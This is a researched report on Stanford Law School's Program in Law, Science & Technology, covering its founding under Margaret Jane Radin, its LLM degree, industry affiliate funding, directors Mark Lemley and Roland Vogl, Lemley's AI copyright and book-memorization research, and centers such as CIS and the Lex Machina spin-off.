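# The Stanford Program in Law, Science & Technology: founding, structure and leadership

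## How the program began and what it does

The Stanford Program in Law, Science & Technology (LST) brings together Stanford Law School's courses, conferences and research centers on technology law, and offers a one-year master's degree for lawyers from abroad. The program dates from the late 1990s, when law professors were working out how contract, property and privacy law applied to the internet. Its first known head was Margaret Jane Radin, a scholar of property and contract. *Mark A. Lemley*, a profile published by the American Constitution Society, lists Lemley as the program's director. Roland Vogl runs the program day to day as executive director.

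The professors who take part in LST belong to the law school's faculty, and most of them also run something else. The program is not a department or a think tank with its own research staff. In late 2026 the faculty list on Stanford Law School's *Stanford Program in Law, Science & Technology* page included Henry Greely, who directs the Center for Law and the Biosciences; Daniel Ho, who directs RegLab, a lab on regulation; and Phillip Malone, who directs the school's legal clinics. Julian Nyarko and Nathaniel Persily co-chair the Stanford Law AI Initiative, the school's newer hub for work on AI. Units with their own leaders therefore do much of the work that appears under LST's name, and it is often hard to separate the program from those units.

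The school gives the program four aims:

- offer every Stanford Law student courses where law meets science and technology
- make lawyers and the public more aware of the technical and ethical problems
- promote informed policy on science and technology
- contribute to the international exchange of ideas in the field

These aims are broad, and none of them refers to a particular technology. Much of the general description around them appears almost word for word in an October 2002 university press release, Stanford News Service's *Stanford Law School launches Center for E-Commerce*. One of the few changes is that the list of people the program serves now begins with students instead of legal professionals. A mission this broad could cover the internet in 2000 and AI in 2026 without changes, so its wording is poor evidence of what the program works on.

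### Before the program

Stanford law students formed the Stanford Law and Technology Association in the fall of 1984, according to *Chronology of Stanford Law School, 1885* (O'Hara, 2005), which Laura O'Hara compiled while working in the school's archives. This was more than a decade before the school had a program for technology. The Stanford Technology Law Review followed in January 1997. It publishes on legal, business and policy questions where intellectual property, science and industry meet. Both groups later became part of LST, which includes four student organizations.

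Between those dates, O'Hara's chronology lists a worldwide symposium on the intellectual property aspects of artificial intelligence, held from March 25 to 27, 1991, by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, copyright and trademarks. The entry gives only a title and a date, with no host or place. Stanford was probably the host, because the entry appears in a history of the law school. O'Hara also warned that she had not checked the entries against other sources and that some of them disagree.

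The symposium was probably not the start of LST, even if Stanford did host it. It took place at least six years before the program began, and no document connects the two. The entry does show that lawyers were treating AI as an intellectual property question before the internet became a place of business. LST's early subjects came from the internet.

### Dating the founding

The usual account is that Radin founded LST and was its first director. The dated records are reasonably consistent with this, but none gives a founding year, and they make it less clear what "director" meant.

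Radin posted a long curriculum vitae, *Margaret Jane Radin*, on her Stanford web page in January 1997. It lists a series of nine seminars she gave at a law firm, her membership of the Association for Computing Machinery, and her role as a co-founder of the Cyberspace Law Institute, but it does not mention LST. With that much detail, she would probably have included a program she was running at her own school, so LST most likely did not exist yet, or existed only as a plan.

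The earliest record of the program (LST) is an author's note in a law review article, Radin and Wagner's *The Myth of Private Ordering* (1998), which gives Radin's title as "a Co-Director" of LST. The issue is dated October 1998, but the article's footnotes cite web pages visited on February 28, 1999, so it came out months after its cover date. Radin could have updated her title at any time before it went to press. LST began between January 1997 and early or mid-1999, so 1998 is a fair guess and the round figure of 2000 is too late.

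*Humans, Computers, and Binding Commitment* (Radin, 2000), the published version of a lecture Radin gave in October 1999, still lists her as a co-director. She therefore shared the post for at least a year or so, with a colleague who is not named in either note. Two people may have founded the program together. By October 2002 the Stanford News Service was calling her the director. The title "founding director" in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Margaret Jane Radin* refers to the Center for E-Commerce, which Stanford opened inside LST in 2002, not to LST itself.

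### What the early program worked on

Radin's articles from these years are a good guide to what "law, science and technology" meant at the start. Radin and Wagner argued that contract and property already depend on a state, because someone has to enforce agreements and decide when fraud or duress makes them void. They were responding to some writers in the late 1990s who hoped that people online could govern themselves by contract and custom, without much help from any state. A community held together only by custom can manage without courts, but a member it expels has no guarantee of a fair process.

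Radin and Wagner's test case was domain names, the addresses of websites. The engineers who designed the system in the 1980s treated names as a commons, open to whoever came first, and nobody needed property rules because one name was about as good as another. After businesses arrived, registrations rose from 156,961 in October 1995 to more than two million by early 1998, and speculators registered large companies' trademarks to sell the names back to them. Radin and Wagner argued that the lack of clear rights then became expensive, and that it became urgent to decide which authority should define and enforce them. They wanted people to debate how best to combine law and custom instead of choosing one or the other.

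In the 1999 lecture, Radin turned from property to contract and distinguished two views of what a contract is. In one, two people understand the terms and agree to them. In the other, which economists tend to use, the terms are part of the product, like a chip inside a radio that the buyer never sees. Online terms of service fit the second view much better, yet judges and ordinary people still talk as though they were based on consent. If a user never scrolls down to the link, it is unclear what justifies holding that user to the terms.

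In the lecture, Radin described "electronic agents", programs that negotiate and conclude deals with other programs, which companies were then developing mainly to order supplies. She expected that such programs might soon shop for people and organize their homes. She used the word "agent" reluctantly, because such a program only carries out instructions, while a human agent can give or refuse consent. She thought the shared word might obscure whether anybody had consented at all. Lawyers now ask similar questions about AI systems. Radin treated the problem as part of the contract law of electronic commerce, the field she and her colleagues built up.

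The program's public events had the same focus. On February 6 and 7, 2000, LST and the Stanford Technology Law Review joined the Stanford Law Review in presenting the conference "Cyberspace and Privacy: A New Legal Paradigm?" More than 40 experts from universities, government and business attended, including speakers from Hewlett-Packard and the Department of Justice. Introducing the published papers in *President's Pages*, Plasse explained that the organizers wanted to know whether internet technology had outpaced the law that protects privacy. The speakers did not agree that it had. Richard Epstein argued that cyberspace had added nothing qualitatively new to the debate, while Anita Allen revisited her earlier writing on privacy in light of the new medium. Others, including Pamela Samuelson and Jonathan Zittrain, discussed the policy problem of intimate personal information on the web.

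LST was one of three presenters here, and the law review's students published the results. Programs like this one, without their own research staff, often lend their name and contacts to projects that others also run.

### The master's degree

LST has its own degree, the LLM in Law, Science & Technology. An LLM is a master's degree in law, which in the United States mostly attracts lawyers who trained elsewhere. Stanford's first class under the new LLM program arrived on September 3, 2002. O'Hara records 18 students in it, alongside 172 starting the ordinary three-year law degree. Stanford Magazine's *Campus Notebook* (2002) reported that the 18 were split between two tracks, one in corporate governance and practice and the other in law, science and technology, so only some of them were in LST's track. Radin directed the technology track.

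Under the current rules in Stanford Law School's *LLM in Law, Science & Technology*, applicants must have a first law degree from outside the United States and, normally, two years of legal practice. Students spend a nine-month academic year at Stanford and take 35 to 45 units. They must take Introduction to American Law, Professional Responsibility, and LST Colloquium I and II. Those who want to sit the New York bar exam must also take an approved course in advanced legal writing. Greely supervises the degree.

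Only the colloquium is specific to the field. Students choose the rest of their courses from the law school's wider catalog, and the school sends them a list of recommendations before they enroll.

Stanford Law School's description of the degree covers e-commerce, jurisdiction and disputes in cyberspace, biotechnology and health science, intellectual property and contracts in the global information economy, venture capital, and high-technology start-ups. It does not list AI as a subject. The subjects closely resemble the list of innovative courses in the 2002 press release, which had e-commerce, intellectual property in cyberspace, biotechnology law, venture capital, and technology as a business asset.

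An LLM student in 2026 can very probably fill much of the year with AI courses. *Tech Law and Policy*, Stanford Law School's broader overview of the field, lists AI first among its topics. The same description still refers to a database of intellectual property lawsuits in the future tense, so it has probably not been revised for a long time. But the old wording does show that the school has not rebuilt the degree's public identity around AI, although it has had plenty of time to do so.

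### Who pays, and what they get

Part of LST's money comes from industry affiliates, which are companies and law firms that pay membership fees. Stanford Law School's *LST Industry Affiliate Program* lists the fee for a company as $100,000 a year. A law firm pays $32,500 for one year or $75,000 for three. The money supports research, teaching and program development across LST's centers. The fees alone don't show what share of the budget comes from affiliates.

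In return, members can nominate speakers and suggest content for LST events. The school names three of these events: the Advanced Patent Law Institute, which Stanford runs with Berkeley; the FutureLaw conference of CodeX, the school's center for legal informatics; and a conference on best practices in the digital economy. Eventbrite's *Stanford Program in Law, Science & Technology* page lists the 23rd annual edition of the digital economy conference. Members can also nominate two people to attend these events. They receive LST's publications, and LST credits them in its printed and online materials. Once a year they can join advisory board and conference planning meetings to give their views on research and programs.

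Membership certainly buys some access. A company with a stake in patent law can propose who should speak to practitioners about it, through a formal channel that a consumer group without $100,000 lacks. Members also renew every calendar year, so the staff have a continuing reason to keep them content.

But members can only nominate, not choose. The membership terms give them no vote on speakers, no review of papers before publication and no part in appointing faculty. The vaguest term is the invitation to give input on research, which could mean anything from an hour's discussion to real influence over what the centers study next. Finding out which would require records of what members asked for and what LST then did. The terms show that members have an opportunity for influence, but not that any member has changed a conference program or a research finding.

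The law school refers prospective members to Stanford's university-wide policy on industrial affiliate programs. The school's own list of fees and benefits sets no firm limits on what an affiliate may ask for, so any such limits would have to come from that policy.

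## Mark Lemley as director and Roland Vogl as executive director

Mark Lemley, a professor of intellectual property and antitrust law, has directed LST since 2004. Roland Vogl, a lawyer and entrepreneur from Austria, is its executive director. The director of a program like this gives it academic standing and can steer its events toward subjects he thinks important, but he can't tell other professors what to study, and he spends most of his time on his own teaching and writing. The executive director deals with member companies, organizes events and keeps the program running between them.

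Lemley's curriculum vitae lists a few hundred publications but mentions the directorship in part of one line, without describing what the role involves.

### Lemley's route to Stanford

Lemley earned his bachelor's degree at Stanford in 1988 and finished first in his class at Berkeley's law school in 1991. He clerked for a federal appeals judge, practiced at two law firms, and taught at the University of Texas from 1994 to 2000. He then moved to Berkeley, where he co-directed the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, a program much like LST, until 2003. He came to Stanford as a visiting professor that fall.

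Lemley joined permanently the next year. In his March curriculum vitae, Lemley (2026) lists his Stanford chair and the LST directorship in a single entry that begins in 2004. According to a profile at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), he was at Berkeley until June of that year. Because the entry combines both positions, he could have become director slightly after taking the chair. Radin was still director in October 2002, and no known record names anyone in the post between her and Lemley. He most likely succeeded her directly, but an acting director who served for a few months might have left little record.

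He still held the title in 2026. The March curriculum vitae lists it as current, as does Stanford Law School's *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. That page is undated, but it must be later than September 2025 because it describes liftlab, a lab for legal AI tools that opened that month. Stanford Law School's *Mark Lemley*, a biography on the website of a 2026 summer school on intellectual property, also gives him the title, but it is weaker evidence because it still lists him at a law firm he left in 2022.

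An older biography, the Federalist Society's *Mark Lemley*, also lists him as director of the LLM in LST, which Greely now supervises.

### From patents to AI

Lemley's early work was on patents and antitrust. One of his first articles, in 1990, was about patent misuse, the rule that stops patent owners from stretching their rights too far. In 1995 he wrote about the license terms that software companies put inside the package. In 2001 he and Lawrence Lessig, a scholar of internet law, argued for preserving the internet's original design as broadband spread. These interests overlapped with Radin's, so LST stayed in the same field when the director changed.

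Lemley first published on robots in 2019, with "Remedies for Robots", which he wrote with Bryan Casey, then also at Stanford Law School. From 2023 he often worked with computer scientists, including Peter Henderson and Percy Liang, on fair use, free speech and liability for harmful AI output. As of March 2026, his forthcoming articles still included several on his older subjects of patents, trademarks and antitrust. His courses range from Patent Law to The Ethical Robot.

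### The case for "fair learning"

Lemley made his main argument about AI and copyright before ChatGPT came out. In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey (2020) noted that a machine learning system needs thousands or millions of examples, and that copyright covers almost every photograph, recording or text it could use. To collect these examples, a company has to copy them, and a copy can infringe even if it never leaves the company. AI companies therefore rely on fair use, the rule that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. Courts look at the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, among other factors.

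Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. Lemley and Casey's central argument was that courts should favor fair use when someone copies a work only to get at the part that copyright does not protect. The software in a self-driving car, for example, needs photographs of stop signs to learn what a stop sign looks like, but the photographer's choice of lighting is of no use to it. They wanted the same rule for people, and one of their examples was a lawsuit over photocopied journal articles whose readers cared only about the science.

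They added two practical arguments. Training sets contain works from so many copyright owners that no company could license them all, so a successful copyright claim would usually stop the use without getting anyone paid. Wide access to data should also make AI systems safer and fairer, partly because outsiders could check the data for bias. The published version of *Fair Learning* (2021) also says that fair use is much harder to defend when a company wants the expression itself, as when it trains a system to write songs in the style of Ariana Grande.

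The main objection is that a model may produce text that competes in the market with the books it was trained on, even if the company copied them only so that the model could learn how language works. Benjamin Sobel raised this kind of problem in a comment to the US patent office, pointing to companies that already sold AI-made pictures and music.

Two federal judges in California split over the objection in 2025. The legal scholar Lee (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that both judges found training a language model highly transformative, meaning that it serves a very different purpose from the original work. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, and saw no harm that copyright law should prevent. Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a language model lets one user mass-produce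 commercial text. Mass Law Blog, which reported the split, calls this kind of harm "dilution." Meta still won, but Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, note that the judge stressed how little evidence the authors who sued had offered about the market.

The objection is weak against software that recognizes stop signs but strong against today's chatbots. Lemley and Casey counted text generators among the systems that need only the unprotected part of a work. That was easier to accept in 2020, when few people would have used such a system in place of a human writer. Their licensing argument has also weakened, because some owners now license content to AI companies. It still holds for much of the data, since these deals leave out millions of small owners. Lemley wrote about the antitrust side of such licensing in November 2025.

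### How much models memorize

It is harder to argue that a model took only ideas from a book if someone can extract the book's text from the model. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how often this is possible. A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, designed and ran the experiments. Lemley and Amy Cyphert, a law scholar at West Virginia University, led the legal analysis.

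The revised study covers 14 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The team tested them on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several AI companies have used for training. They drew 100 at random and chose the other 100, which included popular titles, obscure ones, and books by authors suing Meta.

The researchers cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with a new passage starting about every ten characters. They gave a model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For a passage $z$, this is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens:

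$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

The product shrinks quickly, so a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance has only about a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. The team counted a passage as extracted, and so as memorized, if its probability was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 tries. To check the threshold, they ran the test on books published after the models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations came near 0.1%.

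They then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its text, measured in characters, that falls inside at least one extracted continuation. The table gives coverage at three stricter thresholds for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey. The case against Meta, the company behind the Llama models, is named after Kadrey.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
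|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the basic 0.1% threshold, coverage of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B was about 96%, but the model had memorized only about 0.6% of passages across all of Books3. AI companies like to cite such low averages, but a model with a low average can still contain almost all of a particular book. Models of similar size also differed a lot. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 4% for a model from DeepSeek. Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books.

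The low figures depend on the length of the prompt, so a book with low coverage on short prompts may have much higher coverage on longer ones. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

The team also tried to get all of *Harry Potter* out of Llama 3.1 70B. They typed "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first line, and let the model keep going from its own output. They intervened only to add the next chapter heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. This was the extreme case, and the results for most of the other books they tested were very different.

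These results are awkward for both sides in court. AI companies have argued that their models hold only statistical correlations, but that poorly describes what Llama 3.1 70B holds of *Harry Potter*. If the model is legally a copy of the book, every download of the model could be an infringing distribution, and Cooper and colleagues conservatively guess that there have been a million downloads. Courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work and order infringing copies destroyed.

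Authors can't say that a model is a copy of everything in its training data. They will also find it hard to bring a class action over memorization, because the members must share common facts and each book has to be tested separately. The models had memorized almost none of Kadrey's novel, for example. The study doesn't resolve whether training is fair use, which is a separate question from whether a model contains a copy.

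HAI supported the work with a seed grant, and Daniel Ho of RegLab supplied computing. LST does not appear in the acknowledgments, and there is no sign that the program organized this AI research by its director.

### The 2026 papers

Lemley next asked whether a model that could reproduce a book is itself a copy of that book. Courts had paid little attention to this question until November 2025, when a German court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics and a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not a copy of the photographs at issue. American courts had not yet faced the question. The answer matters because if a model contains a copy, a company can infringe by making or downloading the model, even if nobody ever asks it for the book.

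Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They think current law leads to this approach, but they find the result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes.

Lemley, Cooper and others also wrote two technical papers in 2026 on how to measure extraction. *Estimating Near-Verbatim Extraction Risk in Language Models with Decoding-Constrained Beam Search* deals with near-copies, which can also infringe. Cooper and colleagues say it shows that a passage that seems to take a thousand tries to extract can often come out almost word for word in one. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* looks more closely at where to set the threshold.

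The near-copy result is a problem for the functional approach. If a model is a copy whenever extraction is easy, a better extraction method could make a lawful model unlawful even if nobody changes the model. A judge would have to decide whether to consider an ordinary user's methods or an expert's.

### Legal practice and the break with Meta

Lemley has also practiced law for more than 30 years and litigated more than 100 cases. His clients have included Google, Amazon, Facebook, Netflix and the biotechnology company Genentech. He has represented the defendants in the AI copyright cases Andersen v. Stability AI, Kadrey v. Meta and Bartz v. Anthropic. He discusses all three cases in his articles, where he discloses that he worked on them.

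On January 13, 2025, Lemley announced on LinkedIn that he had dropped Meta as a client. He blamed what he called the "descent into toxic masculinity and Neo-Nazi madness" of Facebook and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In a fuller explanation reported in the ABA Journal's *Stanford Law prof fires Meta as client*, he accused Zuckerberg of encouraging disinformation and hate speech and of targeting LGBTQ people on the site and at the company. Meta had just announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, change its rules on hateful conduct and close its diversity programs.

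Lemley still thought Meta was "on the right side in the generative AI copyright dispute", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Lawyer Lemley Quits AI Case Citing Zuckerberg ‘Descent’* (2025). Wired's *Neo-Nazi Madness* (2025) likewise reported that the merits of the case had nothing to do with his decision to withdraw. Michael Frisch, the ethics counsel at Georgetown's law school, saw nothing wrong with the withdrawal but thought that publicly criticizing a client might raise ethics concerns.

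These clients are relevant when weighing Lemley's views on fair use. He has argued one side of the dispute in court, and before that he had worked for nearly every large internet company. But "Fair Learning" appeared more than three years before Kadrey and other authors sued Meta, so that case can't be the source of his position. Some of his research is also unfavorable to AI companies. In 2023 he, Henderson and others warned that fair use might not fully protect models trained on copyrighted data, and the most damaging result in the memorization study concerns a Meta model.

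Lemley seems to have stopped practicing law during 2026. His March CV still listed him as counsel at the firm Lex Lumina, but in the article with Cooper he reported having no clients as of July. Stanford Law School's current profile describes his practice in the past tense.

### Vogl's work at LST and CodeX

Vogl grew up in Austria and came to Stanford as a student in 1999, according to ABA Journal (2017). He liked the idea of a place where people solved problems more by building new systems than by making policy. He already had a law degree from Innsbruck, and he earned a master's degree from Stanford in 2000 and a doctorate from Innsbruck in 2002. Stanford Law School's *Roland Vogl* also lists jobs at the European Parliament, the European Commission and the law firm Fenwick & West, where he was an intellectual property associate.

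Vogl was the first teaching fellow of the LLM in Law, Science & Technology, so he probably started around 2002, when the degree began. His profiles do not include the date of his appointment as executive director. A 2003 appointment would fit but is unconfirmed. He had the title by March 2017.

LST's routine work includes affiliate memberships, yearly conferences and a summer school on intellectual property. Executive directors usually handle such work, though Vogl's profiles don't describe his part in each activity. He is also a lecturer at the law school and a visiting professor of US intellectual property law at the University of Vienna.

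Vogl devotes much of his attention to CodeX, which he co-founded and also runs as executive director. An older Stanford Law School profile gives his title as executive director of LST and describes his focus as legal informatics at CodeX. The newer profile still lists his LST title but doesn't mention LST in describing his current work. A 2026 Stanford Law School conference biography lists CodeX as his only affiliation. Biographies are a rough guide to how he divides his time, but these suggest that LST's senior staff member now works mainly for CodeX, one of its centers.

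Vogl also co-founded SIPX, a copyright technology business that ProQuest bought in 2015, and Merico, which makes software for measuring engineers' work. He still sits on Merico's board and is a partner at the venture capital firm Antiportfolio Ventures. He advises legal technology and AI companies including Midpage.ai, Lawgood and Clairvolex. Lemley, who co-founded the litigation data company Lex Machina, has been on Clairvolex's advisory board since 2021, so both leaders of LST advise a company that sells the kind of AI-based legal technology CodeX studies.

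## The centers for internet, commerce, biosciences and patent research

LST's centers do most of the work that appears under its name, but in very different ways. The Center for Internet and Society (CIS) went to court for students and artists. The Center for E-Commerce, which opened two years later, held conferences for lawyers who advise companies.

### The Center for Internet and Society

Lawrence Lessig founded CIS in 2000, after heading a similar center at Harvard. He wanted it to study how the technical design of the internet affects civil liberties and innovation. Kirby (2001) reported in *Rights Advocate Starts Stanford Tech Law Center* that one early question was whether cable companies should have to let rivals send internet content through their lines. Lessig thought they should, as with telephone lines.

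The center also ran the Cyberlaw Clinic, where students worked on real cases. Six students joined for its first term in early 2001. Jennifer Granick, the clinic's director, had been a criminal defense lawyer for people accused of hacking. She thought the work was important because public interest internet law had no rich lobbying group behind it.

The clinic's case against Diebold, a maker of electronic voting machines, is an example. In early 2003 somebody obtained thousands of the company's internal emails and put them online. In some, employees acknowledged problems with the machines. Two Swarthmore College students, Nelson Pavlosky and Luke Smith, posted copies, and the online newspaper IndyMedia linked to the archive.

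Diebold wrote to their internet providers, citing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), rather than suing any of them for copyright infringement. Under this law, a provider that stores infringing material for a customer can avoid liability by taking it down promptly when the copyright owner complains. A provider therefore has good reason to remove the material before the customer has a chance to dispute the complaint.

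Swarthmore made the students take the emails down. The Online Policy Group (OPG), a nonprofit that connected IndyMedia to the internet, refused to act. OPG said it didn't control IndyMedia's server and couldn't remove an individual link without cutting off the whole newspaper, as Judge Jeremy Fogel (2004) recorded in *Online Policy Group v. Diebold*.

OPG and the students sued Diebold. O'Hara lists the students as the clinic's clients and OPG as a client of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The plaintiffs relied on section 512(f) of the DMCA, under which anyone who "knowingly" makes a false claim of infringement must pay for the harm it causes. The two sides disagreed about what "knowingly" requires. According to Stanford CIS's *For the First Time, a Federal Court Finds Misuse* (2004), the plaintiffs proposed a test based on whether the copyright claim would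 probably succeed in court, while Diebold wanted liability only for frivolous claims.

Fogel rejected both tests. He decided that a sender acts knowingly if it knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the claim was false. Diebold failed this test because it had no plans to sell the emails, so publication could not hurt a market for them, and its critics were using them to inform a public debate. EFF's *Voting Machine Company Liable for Damages, Costs in Landmark Ruling* quotes his finding that "no reasonable copyright holder could have believed" that copyright protected the emails about technical problems.

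Diebold then agreed to pay $125,000. The plaintiffs had asked for only $5,185.50 in damages on top of legal fees, so most of the money presumably covered their lawyers' costs. According to EFF's *False Accusation of Infringement Results in Hefty Payment of Legal Fees, Damages*, no company had been held liable under section 512(f) before. The sum was small for a company like Diebold, and one trial judge's reading of a law doesn't bind other judges. But companies now risked having to pay if they used copyright to suppress embarrassing documents.

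In 2006 CIS added the Fair Use Project, which Anthony Falzone co-founded and led until 2012. It offered free lawyers to writers, filmmakers and artists facing what Falzone, in *Fair Use Project*, called unmerited copyright claims. Stanford CIS's *Anthony Falzone* lists his main cases. He represented the artist Shepard Fairey against the Associated Press over the "Obama Hope" posters, and the publisher of a Harry Potter reference book against J.K. Rowling and Warner Brothers. He also argued at the Supreme Court, on behalf of the conductor Lawrence Golan, that Congress could not remove works from the public domain.

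### Google's money

Google pledged $2 million to CIS in December 2006, according to Campus Technology's *News Update* (2006). Stanford Law School reported that Lessig, who then directed both CIS and the Fair Use Project, planned to use the money to "build a network of legal resources". Google had a large stake in fair use, which CIS went to court to extend. *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*, a report by Campaign for Accountability, a group critical of Google, describes complaints in 2006 that Stanford had tailored its research to the company's interests.

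In September 2014, ProPublica's *Stanford Promises Not to Use Google Money for Privacy Research* reported on a court filing in which Stanford wrote that Google's funding since 2013 was "specifically designated" not to pay for the center's privacy work. James Grimmelmann, an internet law scholar at the University of Maryland, objected that such a condition would also damage research on other subjects. A study of e-book piracy, for example, could easily lead to questions about how publishers track readers.

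Granick, who had drafted the filing, replied that the sentence did not match the center's policies. She said CIS had asked Google to support other projects because it already had other money for privacy research. Barbara van Schewick, the center's faculty director, also denied that the center had made any promise, according to The Stanford Daily's *Law School refutes accusation that it segregates Google funding from privacy research* (2014). Grimmelmann backed off his criticism after reading the filing. The blog post *Stanford, Google, Privacy, Money, Ethics* quotes the passage at length, and the disputed sentence falls between an explanation that all gifts are unrestricted and examples of the center's independence. That makes Granick's explanation more believable, because a secret restriction would be out of place there.

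The center's research also counts against the charge. In 2012 Jonathan Mayer, a CIS researcher, helped show that Google was getting around privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. Google paid a $22.5 million fine.

Google's funding did affect which cases CIS would take, even if Google never asked for that. According to an older funding statement from Stanford CIS, the center "avoids litigation if it involves Google", and The Intercept's *Tech Money Lurks Behind Government Privacy Conference* (2016) found the same rule on the center's website. The stated reason was to avoid conflicts of interest, and the rule kept CIS from defending Google as well as from suing it. But it also meant that a center founded partly to bring internet cases would not bring one against one of the largest internet companies.

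CIS has also received money from class action settlements. When it is impractical to pay every member of a class, a court can approve payments to nonprofits that work on related problems, an arrangement called cy pres. Its awards include money from privacy cases against Google in 2011 and 2013 and against Facebook in 2016. In 2012 a Fortune article suggested that the two companies were using such settlements to fund groups that took their side against copyright owners. Granick (2012), in *No Surprise, CIS Reliably Sides With Users*, called this alliance a myth, partly because Google had become a media company with deals for original content on YouTube. Her point shows that Google's interests in copyright were mixed, but it leaves open whether a defendant should have any say in which critics receive its money.

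The dispute is now mostly historical. As of August 2026, Stanford CIS's *About Us* page listed Google's latest gift as 2018 and no gifts from any donor after 2019. The page names two people under faculty and staff, van Schewick and an associate director, and a wider group of affiliates. It doesn't mention the Cyberlaw Clinic or the Fair Use Project. The law school's page on the LLM degree still describes both as running, but they have probably closed or gone dormant.

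### Commerce, biosciences and transatlantic law

Stanford announced the Center for E-Commerce on October 8, 2002, with Ian Ballon, a partner at a commercial law firm, as its executive director. The center opened on October 23 with a conference called "Burst of the Bubble: Lessons and Opportunities from the Dot-Com Collapse". Stanford News Service announced Peter Thiel, who had recently left the top job at PayPal, as the keynote speaker. The conference program was aimed at businesses and their lawyers, and its topics included lawsuits, venture capital, bankruptcy and the security of corporate networks. Marc Rotenberg, who ran a privacy group in Washington, hoped that the center would also make room for consumers and citizens.

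The unit is now the Stanford Center for the Digital Economy. It took this name some time after January 2009, when a Stanford CIS page still used the old one. Ballon remains executive director, though he has moved to another law firm. Stanford Law School describes the center as a "neutral forum" that develops guidelines with industry working groups. The description still includes the phrase "burgeoning field of electronic commerce law" from the 2002 announcement. Companies know best which rules they can follow, so their help makes the guidelines more practical and less likely to require anything expensive. The center's best-known activity is its yearly conference on best practices.

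The Center for Law and the Biosciences is more academic. Henry Greely, who also has a courtesy appointment in genetics, directs it and studies how discoveries in biology change society and how the law should respond. Stanford Law School's *Center for Law and the Biosciences* gives no founding date, but the center existed by January 2009. It regularly holds the Law and the Biosciences Workshop, a course that runs for two quarters a year and is also open to the public. Outside experts present research in progress to the students. The center also offers seminars on genetics and neuroscience and holds events with BioLaw, a student group.

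The Transatlantic Technology Law Forum brings together scholars, officials, lawyers and businesspeople from the United States and Europe. Stanford Law School says the forum aims for a "balanced approach" to transatlantic technology law, but its description doesn't name a European partner. The clearest link with Vienna is Vogl's visiting professorship at the university there. The forum was running by January 2009, but it is hard to tell from the general description how active it is now.

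### From a public database to Lex Machina

LST's largest research project of the 2000s was the Stanford IP Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of intellectual property lawsuits. Lawyers and officials often based decisions about patents on their own experience, which Joshua Walker, the project's director, called "anecdata". The clearinghouse would let them check how long cases took, who won, and how much courts awarded. Stanford Law School's *IP Clearinghouse Launched* credits the idea to Lemley and to Matt Lynde of the consulting firm Cornerstone Research. They modeled it on an older Stanford database of securities class actions.

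The data came from PACER, the federal courts' electronic records system. Stanford Law School's *Intellectual Property Litigation Clearinghouse*, an overview written before the launch, explains that the team downloaded cases from more than 90 courts and scanned some other documents by hand. A computer program then separated the records into motions, objections and decisions, and research assistants checked the results.

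LST launched the patent part of its clearinghouse in December 2008 with more than 23,000 cases filed since 2000 (Zuhn, 2008). A little over a year later, the clearinghouse became a company, Lex Machina. By then the database covered more than 100,000 intellectual property and antitrust cases, and the team had spent over 35,000 hours on it. In Stanford Law School's announcement (2010), Lemley explained that LST could not raise enough money to maintain and expand the database. Law firms and businesses would pay for a commercial version, while academics, judges, officials and journalists would keep free access.

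The founders had thought about starting a business well before they ran out of donors. In The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Law School yields new start-up* (2010), Walker said they had seen the commercial value two years earlier, before the public launch. Walker became chief executive and Lemley joined the board. Members of the team owned most of the company, and Stanford kept a share.

The database was useful to paying customers. IEEE Spectrum's *Supercharging Patent Lawyers With AI* lists some questions it could answer, such as which attorney had the best record of defending semiconductor cases, or how a judge had ruled on patent trolls. Litigants can use this information to help them win, and researchers can use it to study whether the system is fair.

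The original funders, which had similar interests, included Intel, Cisco, Oracle, Qualcomm, Genentech and two law firms. Intel and Genentech had also been Lemley's clients, and Walker had worked at Orrick, one of the law firms. The funders had little room to distort the results, because anyone could check the underlying court records. Their support may still have influenced which data the team collected first.

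### Who files patent lawsuits

LST returned to patent data with a project on who files patent lawsuits. It studies non-practicing entities (NPEs), which own patents but don't make products or offer services. Some NPEs are patent assertion entities (PAEs), often called patent trolls, which use patents mainly to collect license fees. Universities and early-stage startups can also be NPEs, so counting all NPE lawsuits would overstate the number filed by PAEs.

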